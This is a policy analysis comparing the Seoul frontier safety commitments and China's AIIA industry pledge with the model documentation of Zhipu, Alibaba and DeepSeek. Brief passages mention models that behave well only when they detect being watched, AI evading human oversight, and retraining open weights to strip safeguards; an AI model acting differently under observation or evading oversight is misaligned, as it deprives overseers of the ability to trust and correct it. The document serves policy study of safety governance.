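# Chinese AI developers' signed safety commitments compared with their model documentation

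## The developers, their models and the two pledges

Chinese companies that build large AI models have signed two sets of voluntary public safety promises. The first is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. The second is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) issued in December 2024. The first seventeen signatories of this AIIA pledge include Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Both texts contain promises to tell the public something about risk. Outsiders can check those promises at least in part by searching the documents that developers publish with their models for tests of severe dangers.

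### Three developers

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that uses the name Z.ai abroad and makes the GLM family of language models. Its backers include Tencent, Xiaomi and companies belonging to Alibaba, which is also a rival, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). Zhipu has traded as Knowledge Atlas Technology since its stock market listing in January 2026, and the South China Morning Post uses that name in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*. In June, *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank in the world's top three on a major benchmark.

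GLM-5.4 followed on 23 November 2026, at first for subscribers to Zhipu's coding service and before the company had finished a safety assessment. Zhipu plans to open the API to outside programmers once the assessment is complete, and to publish the model "responsibly" after that, according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).

Alibaba, the e-commerce group from Hangzhou, makes Qwen. Its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November 2026 with 2.4 trillion parameters. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, notes that Alibaba did not offer it for download, although it had done so with earlier flagships. Сизов (2026), in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg story, adds that Qwen is the world's most downloaded family of open models and that smaller Qwen4 models will follow soon. Alibaba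 also strengthened the safeguards on Qwen4-Max after a series of incidents raised worries about the cyber risks of open models. Tencent and Moonshot, two other Chinese developers, had already taken similar steps.

DeepSeek was a little-known start-up until January 2025, when it released one of the best open models at the time. It had signed the AIIA pledge the month before. Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the state quickly took an interest, and that Premier Li Qiang invited the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the draft of the government's annual work report. DeepSeek also released later models openly, including DeepSeek V4.

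### Open weights and model documentation

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Just Security calls a model "open-weight" when anyone can download its weights for free. All three developers have released open-weight models.

Releasing a model's weights limits what a safety promise can cover. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can watch how people use it, refuse requests, patch a weakness or switch the model off. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this for the copies other people hold, so safety depends almost entirely on what the developer tested before release. Others can also retrain those copies to get round the built-in safeguards. This danger is central to the case that the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* makes for assessing risk before release. Axios' *A Chinese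 lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August as a help to people who defend computer systems, and acknowledged in the same announcement that it would be unable to control how people modified the model after publication.

Chinese officials seem so far to have accepted that bargain. DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 were distributed openly, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* infers from this that Beijing did not regard their open distribution as an unacceptable risk.

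Developers that report on their tests do so in the documents that accompany a release. A technical report is a research paper on how the developer built the model, with sections on architecture, training and benchmark scores. A model card is shorter. It usually appears on the download page and covers the model's purpose, how to run it, its scores and its limitations. A system card covers the whole product, including the filters and monitoring around the model, and tends to focus heavily on safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish one with each major release. Other documents include terms of use and release posts on company websites.

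These labels are only conventions. A developer can put a serious weapons test in a technical report or leave it out of a system card, so a document's contents matter more than its title. The model version tested also matters. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains that GLM-5.3 is the same base model as GLM-5.2 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model's skills and behaviour. A test of GLM-5.2 would therefore not show what GLM-5.3 can do.

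### Frontier risk

A frontier risk is a severe, large-scale harm that a highly capable model could cause or help someone cause. For example, a model might guide a person with no laboratory training through making a biological weapon, correcting mistakes along the way. Many people might die whom the difficulty of the task would otherwise have protected. The other standard cases are serious cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems.

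Many bad answers fall outside the definition. Singer mentions an early DeepSeek model that reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine. The model's safeguards failed, and this might have led to a crime, but the harm would be far smaller than that of an epidemic.

The concept is not purely Western. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* (2024) reports that governments at Seoul recognised a severe risk in AI's possible ability "to evade human oversight". In July 2025 Yu Xiaohui, who heads the state think tank behind the AIIA pledge, warned a Shanghai conference that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, called the warning significant because Yu's institution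 has a role in testing and standards.

The testing that Chinese law requires of developers is mostly for content security, which means keeping a model's output within legal and political limits. Under rules from July 2023, a company must register a chatbot or image generator before offering it to the public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. Registration requires an assessment against a bank of test questions, which focus on content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. A developer can do this testing thoroughly without learning whether its model would help someone build a weapon.

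### How the Seoul commitments came about

The Seoul summit was the second in a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On its first day, 21 May 2024, the hosts announced that 16 companies had agreed to a common set of commitments. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu. Each company promised, among other things, that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures and limits severe risks. In a statement for the Seoul announcement, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, referred to "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". He mentioned the company's participation again at a Beijing conference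 in June.

According to Singer, the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit because they saw that a text on frontier AI would mean little without developers from the second most important country in the field. He concludes that the absence of other Chinese developers was not necessarily due to lack of interest. He may be right, but the invitations are better evidence of the organisers' interest than of the companies'.

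On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added the American firms Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI to the list. That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the commitments, showed no further change as of June 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek have never been on the list. MLex names Alibaba as a backer of both MiniMax and Zhipu, but investing in those companies does not bind Alibaba to their commitments.

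### How the AIIA pledge came about

Three institutions back the Chinese pledge. The AIIA is an industry consortium that works under the guidance of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, runs the AIIA's secretariat and led the work on the pledge. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) followed in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. Its members include CAICT, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own.

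CAICT announced the pledge in December 2024, seven months after Seoul. Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired it, and points to similar promises and some identical wording. He also sees a pattern of China creating a domestic version of an idea before joining an international one, which he argues gives the idea Chinese roots and so legitimacy at home. For example, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the declaration at Bletchley Park. The Seoul commitments differ in centring on thresholds, levels of risk that a company must not exceed, while the Chinese pledge has more on securing data and infrastructure and includes a line on open-source releases.

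The seventeen companies listed in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) include most of China's large developers, among them Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the three described above. Some may be hard to recognize in the English translation in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, which lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax under its corporate name, Xiyu. Concordia AI's list of the participants uses the familiar names.

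| Developer | Seoul commitments | AIIA pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (GLM) | Signed, May 2024 | Signed, December 2024 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Not signed | Signed, December 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Signed, December 2024 |
| MiniMax | Added, February 2025 | Signed, December 2024 |
| 01.AI | Added, February 2025 | Signed, December 2024 |

Of the developers in the first three rows, only Zhipu promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework with thresholds. Alibaba and DeepSeek made no such promise, so anyone who criticizes them for lacking such a framework needs a basis other than the Seoul text.

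In July 2025 CAICT and its partners released a revised version of the pledge under CnAISDA's name. It kept the first five commitments unchanged, rewrote the sixth and added a seventh on international cooperation. Sources disagree about which companies committed to this version. Concordia AI reported that five companies (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) had joined the original seventeen, while AI Frontiers wrote that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. Concordia AI's account is better sourced, because it cites the organisers' own list on a website that CAICT and the AIIA set up. The dispute makes little difference to DeepSeek's position, because its December 2024 signature already covers the five unchanged commitments, including the one on transparency.

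### Voluntary promises

Neither pledge has a body that can investigate or punish signatories. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) calls its commitments "voluntary". Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the British press release but said they would need to be accompanied by regulation. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report from the previous month which found that, of four leading developers that had earlier agreed at Bletchley Park to let outsiders test their models before release, three had not yet given the British safety institute that access. When the magazine asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, a spokesperson said the Seoul agreements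 "speak for themselves".

The AIIA pledge relies on "industry self-regulation", overseen by "all stakeholders", none of whom it names. Singer argues that it carries more weight than this wording suggests, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities and because an earlier AIIA effort, in 2019 and 2020, laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might reasonably keep the pledge to stay on good terms with its ministry or to prepare for a possible law. This pressure may be effective, but the pledge sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. For the revised version, CAICT planned to work with the signatories through disclosure, testing and verification, according to its announcement, which Secrss (2025) reposted.

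## What the Seoul commitments require

The Seoul commitments consist of a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. In the UK government's text, the promise to publish a safety framework is in the preamble. The framework must be "focused on severe risks" and show how the company has kept its promise to develop and deploy frontier models responsibly. It was due by the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

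A few companies already had such frameworks. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### The eight paragraphs

Under paragraph I, a company must assess the risks of its frontier models "across the AI lifecycle". It must do this before deploying a model, but before and during training only "as appropriate". The assessment should cover the model's abilities, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards hold up against foreseeable misuse. If a developer publishes the weights, foreseeable misuse surely includes retraining the model to remove its safeguards, so testing it only with every safeguard in place would be incomplete.

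Paragraph II requires each company to set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company must check whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is to doing so. It should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. One of Anthropic's thresholds, which METR quotes, is a model's ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

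*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) describes a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025 for other developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. A model crosses one red line if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. The framework came out five months after the Seoul deadline, but since then Chinese signatories have been able to base their own frameworks on it.

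Each company sets its own thresholds. It should take input from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the thresholds. A company could therefore set a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this problem early on, noting that where the thresholds are set is crucial but hard to evaluate or to write commitments about.

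Paragraphs III and IV require a company to explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risk below the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights from theft. The company must also set out a procedure for a model that reaches a threshold, and may continue with that model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government put this promise near the top of its press release. But the promise depends on paragraph II, because it can't apply to a company that hasn't set thresholds.

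The last four paragraphs are about the company itself. Under V, it must keep investing in its ability to carry out paragraphs I to IV. Under VI, it must follow paragraphs I to V and assign staff and resources to them. Paragraph VII requires public transparency. Paragraph VIII requires the company to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company that involves no outsiders can still comply with VIII if it says so.

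The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company that trails the leaders could argue that it has no frontier model and therefore nothing to assess. On that strict reading, the commitments would bind only a handful of developers at any time, which is odd for a promise that sixteen companies of very unequal strength made together.

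A developer behind the frontier can still publish a framework explaining when heavier duties begin, as two signatories have done. Magic, an American start-up, published a policy that calls for a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models score above 50% on a coding benchmark. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, presumes that a model is below its thresholds if it performs worse than another company's model that is definitely below them. Zhipu would struggle to use being behind the frontier as a defence, given GLM-5.2's high benchmark ranking.

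### What an outsider can check

Some of these duties produce public evidence, while others concern internal work that outsiders normally learn about only if the company reports it.

| Part of the text | Duty | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Publish a framework on severe risks by the French summit | The framework and its date |
| I | Assess models for risk, including before deployment | Only what the company reports |
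| II | Set thresholds and check models against them | The thresholds; results only if the company reports them |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds | The explanation; testers can also try the safeguards on released models |
| IV | Set out a procedure for models that reach a threshold, and hold back any model that safeguards cannot make safe enough | The procedure; a company can shelve a model without announcing it |
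| V | Keep investing in I–IV | Very little |
| VI | Follow I–V and assign staff and resources | Roles, if the company publishes them |
| VII | Be publicly transparent about I–VI, with an exception | Whatever the company publishes |
| VIII | Explain what part outsiders play, if any | The explanation |

The framework and the thresholds are the easiest to check, because both had a due date. Paragraph II has no date of its own, but according to the British press release, companies would release their thresholds before the French summit. The law firm Freshfields read the commitments the same way in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). A company that published its framework on time but left the thresholds for later would therefore have only partly met the deadline.

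Paragraphs V and VI are at the other end, and the Effective Altruism Forum post labels them "too meta to evaluate". It is hard to tell whether a company is following even a published framework. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded in *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) that Google DeepMind and Meta had published frameworks but that the extent of implementation was unclear. It recorded that Anthropic's framework was already largely in operation, but based this on Anthropic's own survey answers.

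### The transparency exception

Paragraph VII requires companies to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above", except where doing so would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate ...". It is slightly unclear whether the test of disproportionality applies to both increased risk and commercial information, or only to commercial information.

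On either reading, the exception lets a company withhold a good deal of detail, such as the questions from a biological weapons test together with the model's best answers, or how it protects its weights from theft. It is much harder to see how the exception could cover a single sentence stating that the company ran such a test and that the model stayed below the threshold. That sentence would be of almost no use to an attacker and little use to competitors, and embarrassment is not a ground for withholding it.

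The exception also applies only to paragraph VII. The promise to publish a framework is in the preamble, which has no exception. Commercial secrecy would in any case be a weak excuse for not publishing one, since twelve companies that compete fiercely with one another have published theirs.

The exception is looser in practice for two reasons. First, the company itself decides what would be disproportionate, and nobody reviews the decision. Second, companies should share what they cannot publish with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, so a Chinese signatory could in principle have given full test results to the Chinese government without anyone abroad knowing. That would satisfy one sentence of paragraph VII, but the company would still have a duty to tell the public whatever it safely could.

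The preamble also allows companies' approaches to "evolve in the future", provided that they announce the changes and their reasons in public updates. Anthropic has revised its framework often. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions, from 3.0 to 3.4, since February 2026. Under this clause, a company may revise or even weaken its framework, but it may not stop addressing the subject without saying so publicly.

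### Hard cases

Publishing a framework on time does not satisfy paragraph II if the framework has no thresholds. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks, all except those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. These three companies may not all have broken the commitment, because the Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds by estimates of risk, by safeguards or by the setting in which people use a model. Naver's framework sets conditions for halting deployment and Nvidia's sets conditions for halting development, and either might count as a kind of threshold. Cohere's has neither. It covers risks including malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, and it leaves the final decision on whether a product is safe to the chief scientist. Under the Seoul text, it should be "possible to assess whether thresholds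 have been breached", but Cohere's framework seems to give outsiders no way to do this.

A general page on responsible AI falls further short. The preamble calls for a framework on severe risks, and principles about fairness, privacy and human dignity do not meet that requirement. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, a paper by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson from the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies the core areas of a framework as risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. A typical responsible-AI page covers some of the governance and little else. METR treats IBM as such a case because the company summarised its existing governance practices but did not publish a framework for severe risks. A document should be judged by its contents, whatever its title, so a policy with another name could still count.

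Publishing a framework late is a smaller failure than not publishing one. A company that published in the summer of 2025 would have missed the deadline, but it could still do everything else it had promised, since the other duties have no end date. The four late joiners deserve some leniency for missing the deadline because they had only three days to meet it. Short notice no longer excuses a company that still has no published framework more than a year after the deadline.

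Model releases are hardest to judge when a company has set thresholds but reports no results for a particular model. The commitments require a framework, an assessment of each frontier model before deployment, and public transparency about how the company carries this out, but they do not require it to publish evaluation results for each release. A company could arguably meet the transparency requirement with a periodic report covering several models. The preamble also commits companies to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations", and suitable uses, but an ordinary model card with benchmark scores and a list of weaknesses could meet this without any test for frontier risk.

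Paragraph VII requires public transparency about how companies carry out paragraph I, which requires them to assess the risks of every frontier model before deployment. One release without published results is weak evidence that a company has breached paragraph VII. The evidence is strong if the company releases model after model and never mentions an assessment of severe risk, because it has then given the public no transparency about paragraph I. Even then, the public could not conclude that the company had done no tests.

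California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, explicitly requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators before or when it deploys each new frontier model. Some companies have made similar promises in their own frameworks. Amazon promises to publish information about its frontier safety evaluations in the documentation for each launch, and OpenAI says it will release the scope of its tests, the results in each risk category and its reasons for deployment. A signatory that ignored the central duty to publish a framework has made no such extra promises, so it perversely has fewer specific commitments to break.

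### The signatories at the deadline and since

In February 2025, nine days after the summit opened, the watchdog non-profit The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. It gave six of them an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-. It also found the risk thresholds vague across all the companies.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, gives a more favorable picture because it records whether frameworks were published without grading their contents. In March 2025 it listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (then only a draft) and Nvidia. Ten of those were original signatories. Six companies had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI,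 the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR listed IBM and Samsung separately, Samsung for a framework on AI that runs on the user's own device. Eight of the twenty therefore had no framework that METR counted, including all three Chinese signatories.

The deadline probably pushed some companies to act. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them that year. METR already listed twelve in March, so most of the new ones must have appeared within weeks of the summit. In December 2025, METR still listed the same twelve companies with a framework and the same six without one.

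METR has since redesigned the list, which now includes only published policies, so the list alone no longer shows which signatories lack one. The best later evidence is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which drew on material available up to 3 June 2026. It covers nine companies, but only Mistral and Zhipu of the six on METR's old list. The institute advised both to publish a full framework, and gave the same advice to Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not signatories.

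The companies that published frameworks have kept revising them, sometimes to weaken earlier pledges to pause. The institute notes that five of them, including Meta and xAI, published fuller versions as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The laws behind those deadlines may now explain more of the activity than the Seoul text does. The institute says even the fuller versions sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who has the authority to decide.

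## What the Chinese industry pledge requires and how signatories reported on it

The seventeen companies that endorsed the AIIA pledge on 24 December 2024 promised more about their ordinary work than the Seoul signatories did, but accepted fewer conditions on their most capable models. The pledge has a short preamble and six commitments, with no definitions or deadlines. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) still called it the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety.

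### The six commitments

In the English text from the China AI Industry Alliance, Commitment I requires signatories to put a leader in charge of safety, set up specialist teams to assess risks, and define "realistic safety risk baselines". They must also take appropriate safety measures when they release models openly, and manage risk from development through to deployment. Commitment II requires them to red-team a model before releasing or updating it, which means having testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave.

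Commitment III, on data, requires a company to watch for data poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious material in a model's training data. The company must also encrypt the data that users provide, control who can see it and stop the model from leaking it.

Commitment IV covers the hardware and software that a model runs on. It calls for regular penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in, and for an emergency plan that assigns responsibilities. As an example of what such tests look for, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes a weakness in Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own machine. Ollama leaves a network port open by default and does not check who connects, so an attacker could steal data from a private DeepSeek installation or feed it false information. DeepSeek can't close that port because it owns neither the program nor the machine,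 so Commitment IV does little for people who run downloaded models.

Commitment V is about transparency and Commitment VI is about research. Under Commitment VI, signatories agree to study the risks of new applications, such as autonomous AI agents and AI-controlled robots, and to share their findings publicly. It lists bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" as risks. Signatories also agree to try to build systems that help with society's most pressing problems. The commitment uses "frontier" to describe how new an application is, not how severe the harm could be, so a study of whether a hotel robot treats some guests worse than others would count as frontier safety research.

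The pledge's closest reference to any of the standard frontier risks is the phrase "uncontrollable elements". It does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It covers cyberattacks only as a danger to the company's own systems, not attacks that someone might carry out with a model's help.

### Baselines and open releases

The baselines in Commitment I are the part of the pledge most like the Seoul thresholds, but the resemblance is slight. A company that reaches a Seoul threshold has to follow a procedure and may have to stop. The AIIA pledge does not require a company to publish its baselines, measure its models against them or do anything if a model falls short. The Chinese wording is looser than the English, because the phrase translated as "realistic" (符合实际需求) means something like "in line with actual needs", and the company decides what its needs are.

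CAICT seems to have hoped for more, since it asked signatories to send details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025 so that it could compile good practices. According to Concordia AI, CAICT cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in the request, and encouraged signatories to share their methods for evaluating risk. Both documents are safety frameworks of the kind that the Seoul text requires. CAICT, which drafted the pledge, therefore gave Chinese companies examples of good practice in early 2025, but did not require them to follow those examples.

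A year later, CAICT advised developers to set two kinds of baseline. The first concerns compliance, and CAICT's example is Alibaba, which sets requirements for personal information, content security, model security and intellectual property throughout a product's life. The second concerns frontier risk and determines how much danger a company will accept, and the example is OpenAI. CAICT had by then collected practices from eighteen signatories, and would presumably have cited a Chinese company for the second if it had found a good case. This evidence is only indirect, but it suggests that the baselines signatories reported were mostly about compliance.

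The clause on open releases matters more to GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek than any other clause, but it states only that a company should take "appropriate" safety measures. A developer might filter dangerous material out of the training data, let a small group try the model before publishing the weights, or test what the model can do after someone has retrained it to remove its safeguards. Or it might only attach a licence that forbids illegal use. All of these are safety measures, and the pledge gives no criteria for deciding which are appropriate for a given model.

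In its 2026 report, CAICT acknowledges that simple protections by developers are hard to apply to open models, because harm can arise anywhere along the complicated chain of people who adapt and use them. The clause would be much stronger if it required measures before publication.

### Testing before release

Commitment II is broader than its Seoul counterpart in that it covers AI models in general, including those less advanced than the leading models. It also applies to updates, so Zhipu, for example, could not rely on red-teaming of GLM-5.2 to cover GLM-5.3.

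What counts as a release is less clear. For example, Zhipu offered GLM-5.4 to coding subscribers early, before the safety assessment was finished. If giving paying customers access counts as a release, Zhipu should have red-teamed the model first. It may have done so, since the unfinished part of the assessment could have been something else.

For large models, signatories should give priority to understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in "industry, education, healthcare, finance, and law". This list suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of models that make mistakes in important jobs. Such mistakes are common. CAICT reports that in its own tests, language models hallucinated (produced invented or unfounded statements) more than 10% of the time, and models that also handle images or other media did so more than 30% of the time. Reliability tests are useful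 to a hospital that monitors critically ill patients with AI, but they would not reveal whether the same model could help someone spread a disease.

A company could meet the literal requirements of Commitment II without testing for frontier risks, by testing only for mistakes, leaks and forbidden content. Singer writes that both pledges promise red-teaming to identify severe threats, but this is a generous reading of the Chinese text, which never gives that as the purpose of red-teaming. The reading has some support because the listed subjects are only priorities. A model that reasons well would also be more useful to an attacker than one that reasons badly, and a competent red team might well look into that.

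CAICT's account of red-teaming supports the narrower reading. Its 2026 report describes testers trying to make a model leak information, evade ethical rules or cross "red lines", using long conversations and mixtures of text and images. The report also recommends tests for models that behave well only when they detect signs of being watched, but the research it cites for these tests comes from Western organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a CAICT safety report from November 2025 had already found that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

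Commitment II also doesn't require a company to publish what its testers find. Any duty to do so has to come from Commitment V.

### What the public should be told

Under Commitment V, signatories agree to disclose their safety governance measures, provide clear information about a model's capabilities, fields of use and limitations, and inform the public of potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others". The Chinese wording is slightly stronger than the English on capabilities and limitations, which companies must "publicly disclose" (公开披露).

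Commitment V has no exception like the one in the Seoul text's transparency paragraph, and nothing else in the pledge allows a signatory to keep a potential risk from the public. Signatories have less need for such an exception, though, because they can describe risks in general terms and don't have to base the description on a test.

If a company warns in its chatbot's terms of use that answers may be wrong or offensive, it has told the public about potential risks and so meets a minimal reading of Commitment V. But if its own red team had found that the model could write working malware for a beginner, the same terms would omit the risk the public most needed to know about, and it would be hard to argue that the company had kept the commitment.

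A company that never tested for malware would be in an easier position, because it would have no finding to leave out. Commitments II and V together therefore give a developer little reason to look for frontier risks, since it has to tell the public about any it finds but breaks no explicit promise by not looking. A responsible developer should probably mention the danger of malware even without a test, because that danger is well known by now, but a sentence in the terms of use would be enough.

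The words "or others" mean that a fair check must count warnings in technical reports, on company websites and in user agreements as well as in model cards. The duty to disclose governance measures is even vaguer about where the information should go, since it refers only to "all stakeholders", who might include regulators and business customers as well as the public.

### The two pledges side by side

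| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA pledge, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models | AI models in general, with priorities for large ones |
| Severe risks | The subject of the required framework | Not mentioned |
| Limits | Thresholds, with an explanation of how the company chose them | "Realistic" baselines, undefined |
| Before release | Assess the model's risks | Red-team the model, also before updates |
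| If safeguards can't reduce the risk enough | Do not develop or deploy the model | No equivalent |
| Open releases | No specific line | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Public information | Safety framework; capabilities and limitations; how the company carries out its commitments, with an exception | Governance measures; capabilities and limitations; potential risks, with no stated exception |
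| Deadline | February 2025 for the framework | None |

The two pledges differ most when a model turns out to be too dangerous. Seoul signatories have promised to stop in that case, while AIIA signatories have promised to have a process for "risk identification and mitigation". An AIIA signatory could try to mitigate the risk, fail, and still release the model without breaking the pledge, though its executives might well decide to hold it back.

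Singer suggests that the pledge has no red lines because the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage, and strict limits might have sent the wrong signal. This is plausible, but Chinese official bodies had no general objection to thresholds. CAICT recommended two American frameworks with thresholds to its signatories within months, and AI Frontiers reports that CnAISDA's founding document, from February 2025, refers to "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The drafters may simply have found it easier to get seventeen companies to sign a text without thresholds.

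### The July 2025 revision

CAICT and its partners did not add thresholds when they revised the pledge. The revised version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which they presented in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, also contains no duty to halt. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the institutions behind the revision, released its own framework with red lines at the same conference, so the drafters had a Chinese example to draw on.

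The substance of Commitments I to V did not change. The English version now often says "security and safety" where the earlier one had only "safety", perhaps because the Chinese word 安全 covers both. The new preamble presents the text as an initiative of CnAISDA's members under CAICT's leadership. In English, it also describes self-discipline as a foundation for winning the trust of "the international community", while the Chinese refers only to the trust of society (社会信任). This difference suggests that the translation was written with foreign readers in mind.

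Commitment VI changed most. Signatories still promise to build beneficial systems and share their research. They now also promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse "in frontier fields" and to prevent misuse "in high-risk scenarios", so the pledge addresses frontier misuse more directly. The revision removed the references to agents, robots, bias and discrimination, as well as "uncontrollable elements", the pledge's only phrase about loss of control. Concordia AI sees slightly more emphasis on frontier safety overall, but points out that the text does not define the risks.

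CAICT uses phrases like "high-risk scenarios" loosely. Its 2026 report uses the same Chinese expression (高危场景) for coal mines and the real-time management of power grids, and a very similar one (高危领域) for chemistry and biology. The phrase may therefore not refer to weapons, even though Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, gave his warning about weapons at the session where he and his partners released the text.

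CAICT's November 2025 report makes the weapons reading less certain. According to Concordia AI, the report used "frontier risks" to mean models that resist alignment, the process of making them behave as their developers intend, and AI that develops self-awareness. The 58-page report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, which surprised Concordia AI after Yu's remarks. CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, judging it very severe but unlikely in the near term. A company could probably meet the revised Commitment VI by assessing misuse in whichever new field it thought important. If it chose biology, this would be a real step towards a frontier risk evaluation, and the promise to share research findings would give outsiders some claim to see the results.

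The new Commitment VII is about international cooperation, and a developer could satisfy much of it by sending staff to conferences. Signatories pledge to take part in global discussions on AI safety and share experience in identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They also pledge to support public education and training, to narrow the gap between people and countries that benefit from AI and those that do not.

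### DeepSeek and the supposed second round

Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that DeepSeek was absent from a second round, implying that the company had declined a chance to renew its promises. This would be a worrying sign from one of China's most prominent developers.

The evidence mostly favours the alternative explanation, that companies had nothing new to sign. The revised text was launched in the name of CnAISDA's members, which are universities, laboratories and think tanks, and CAICT's announcement lists no companies. In January 2026 CAICT attributed its total of 22 signatories to the original pledge and mentioned the revision separately, without giving a signatory count for it.

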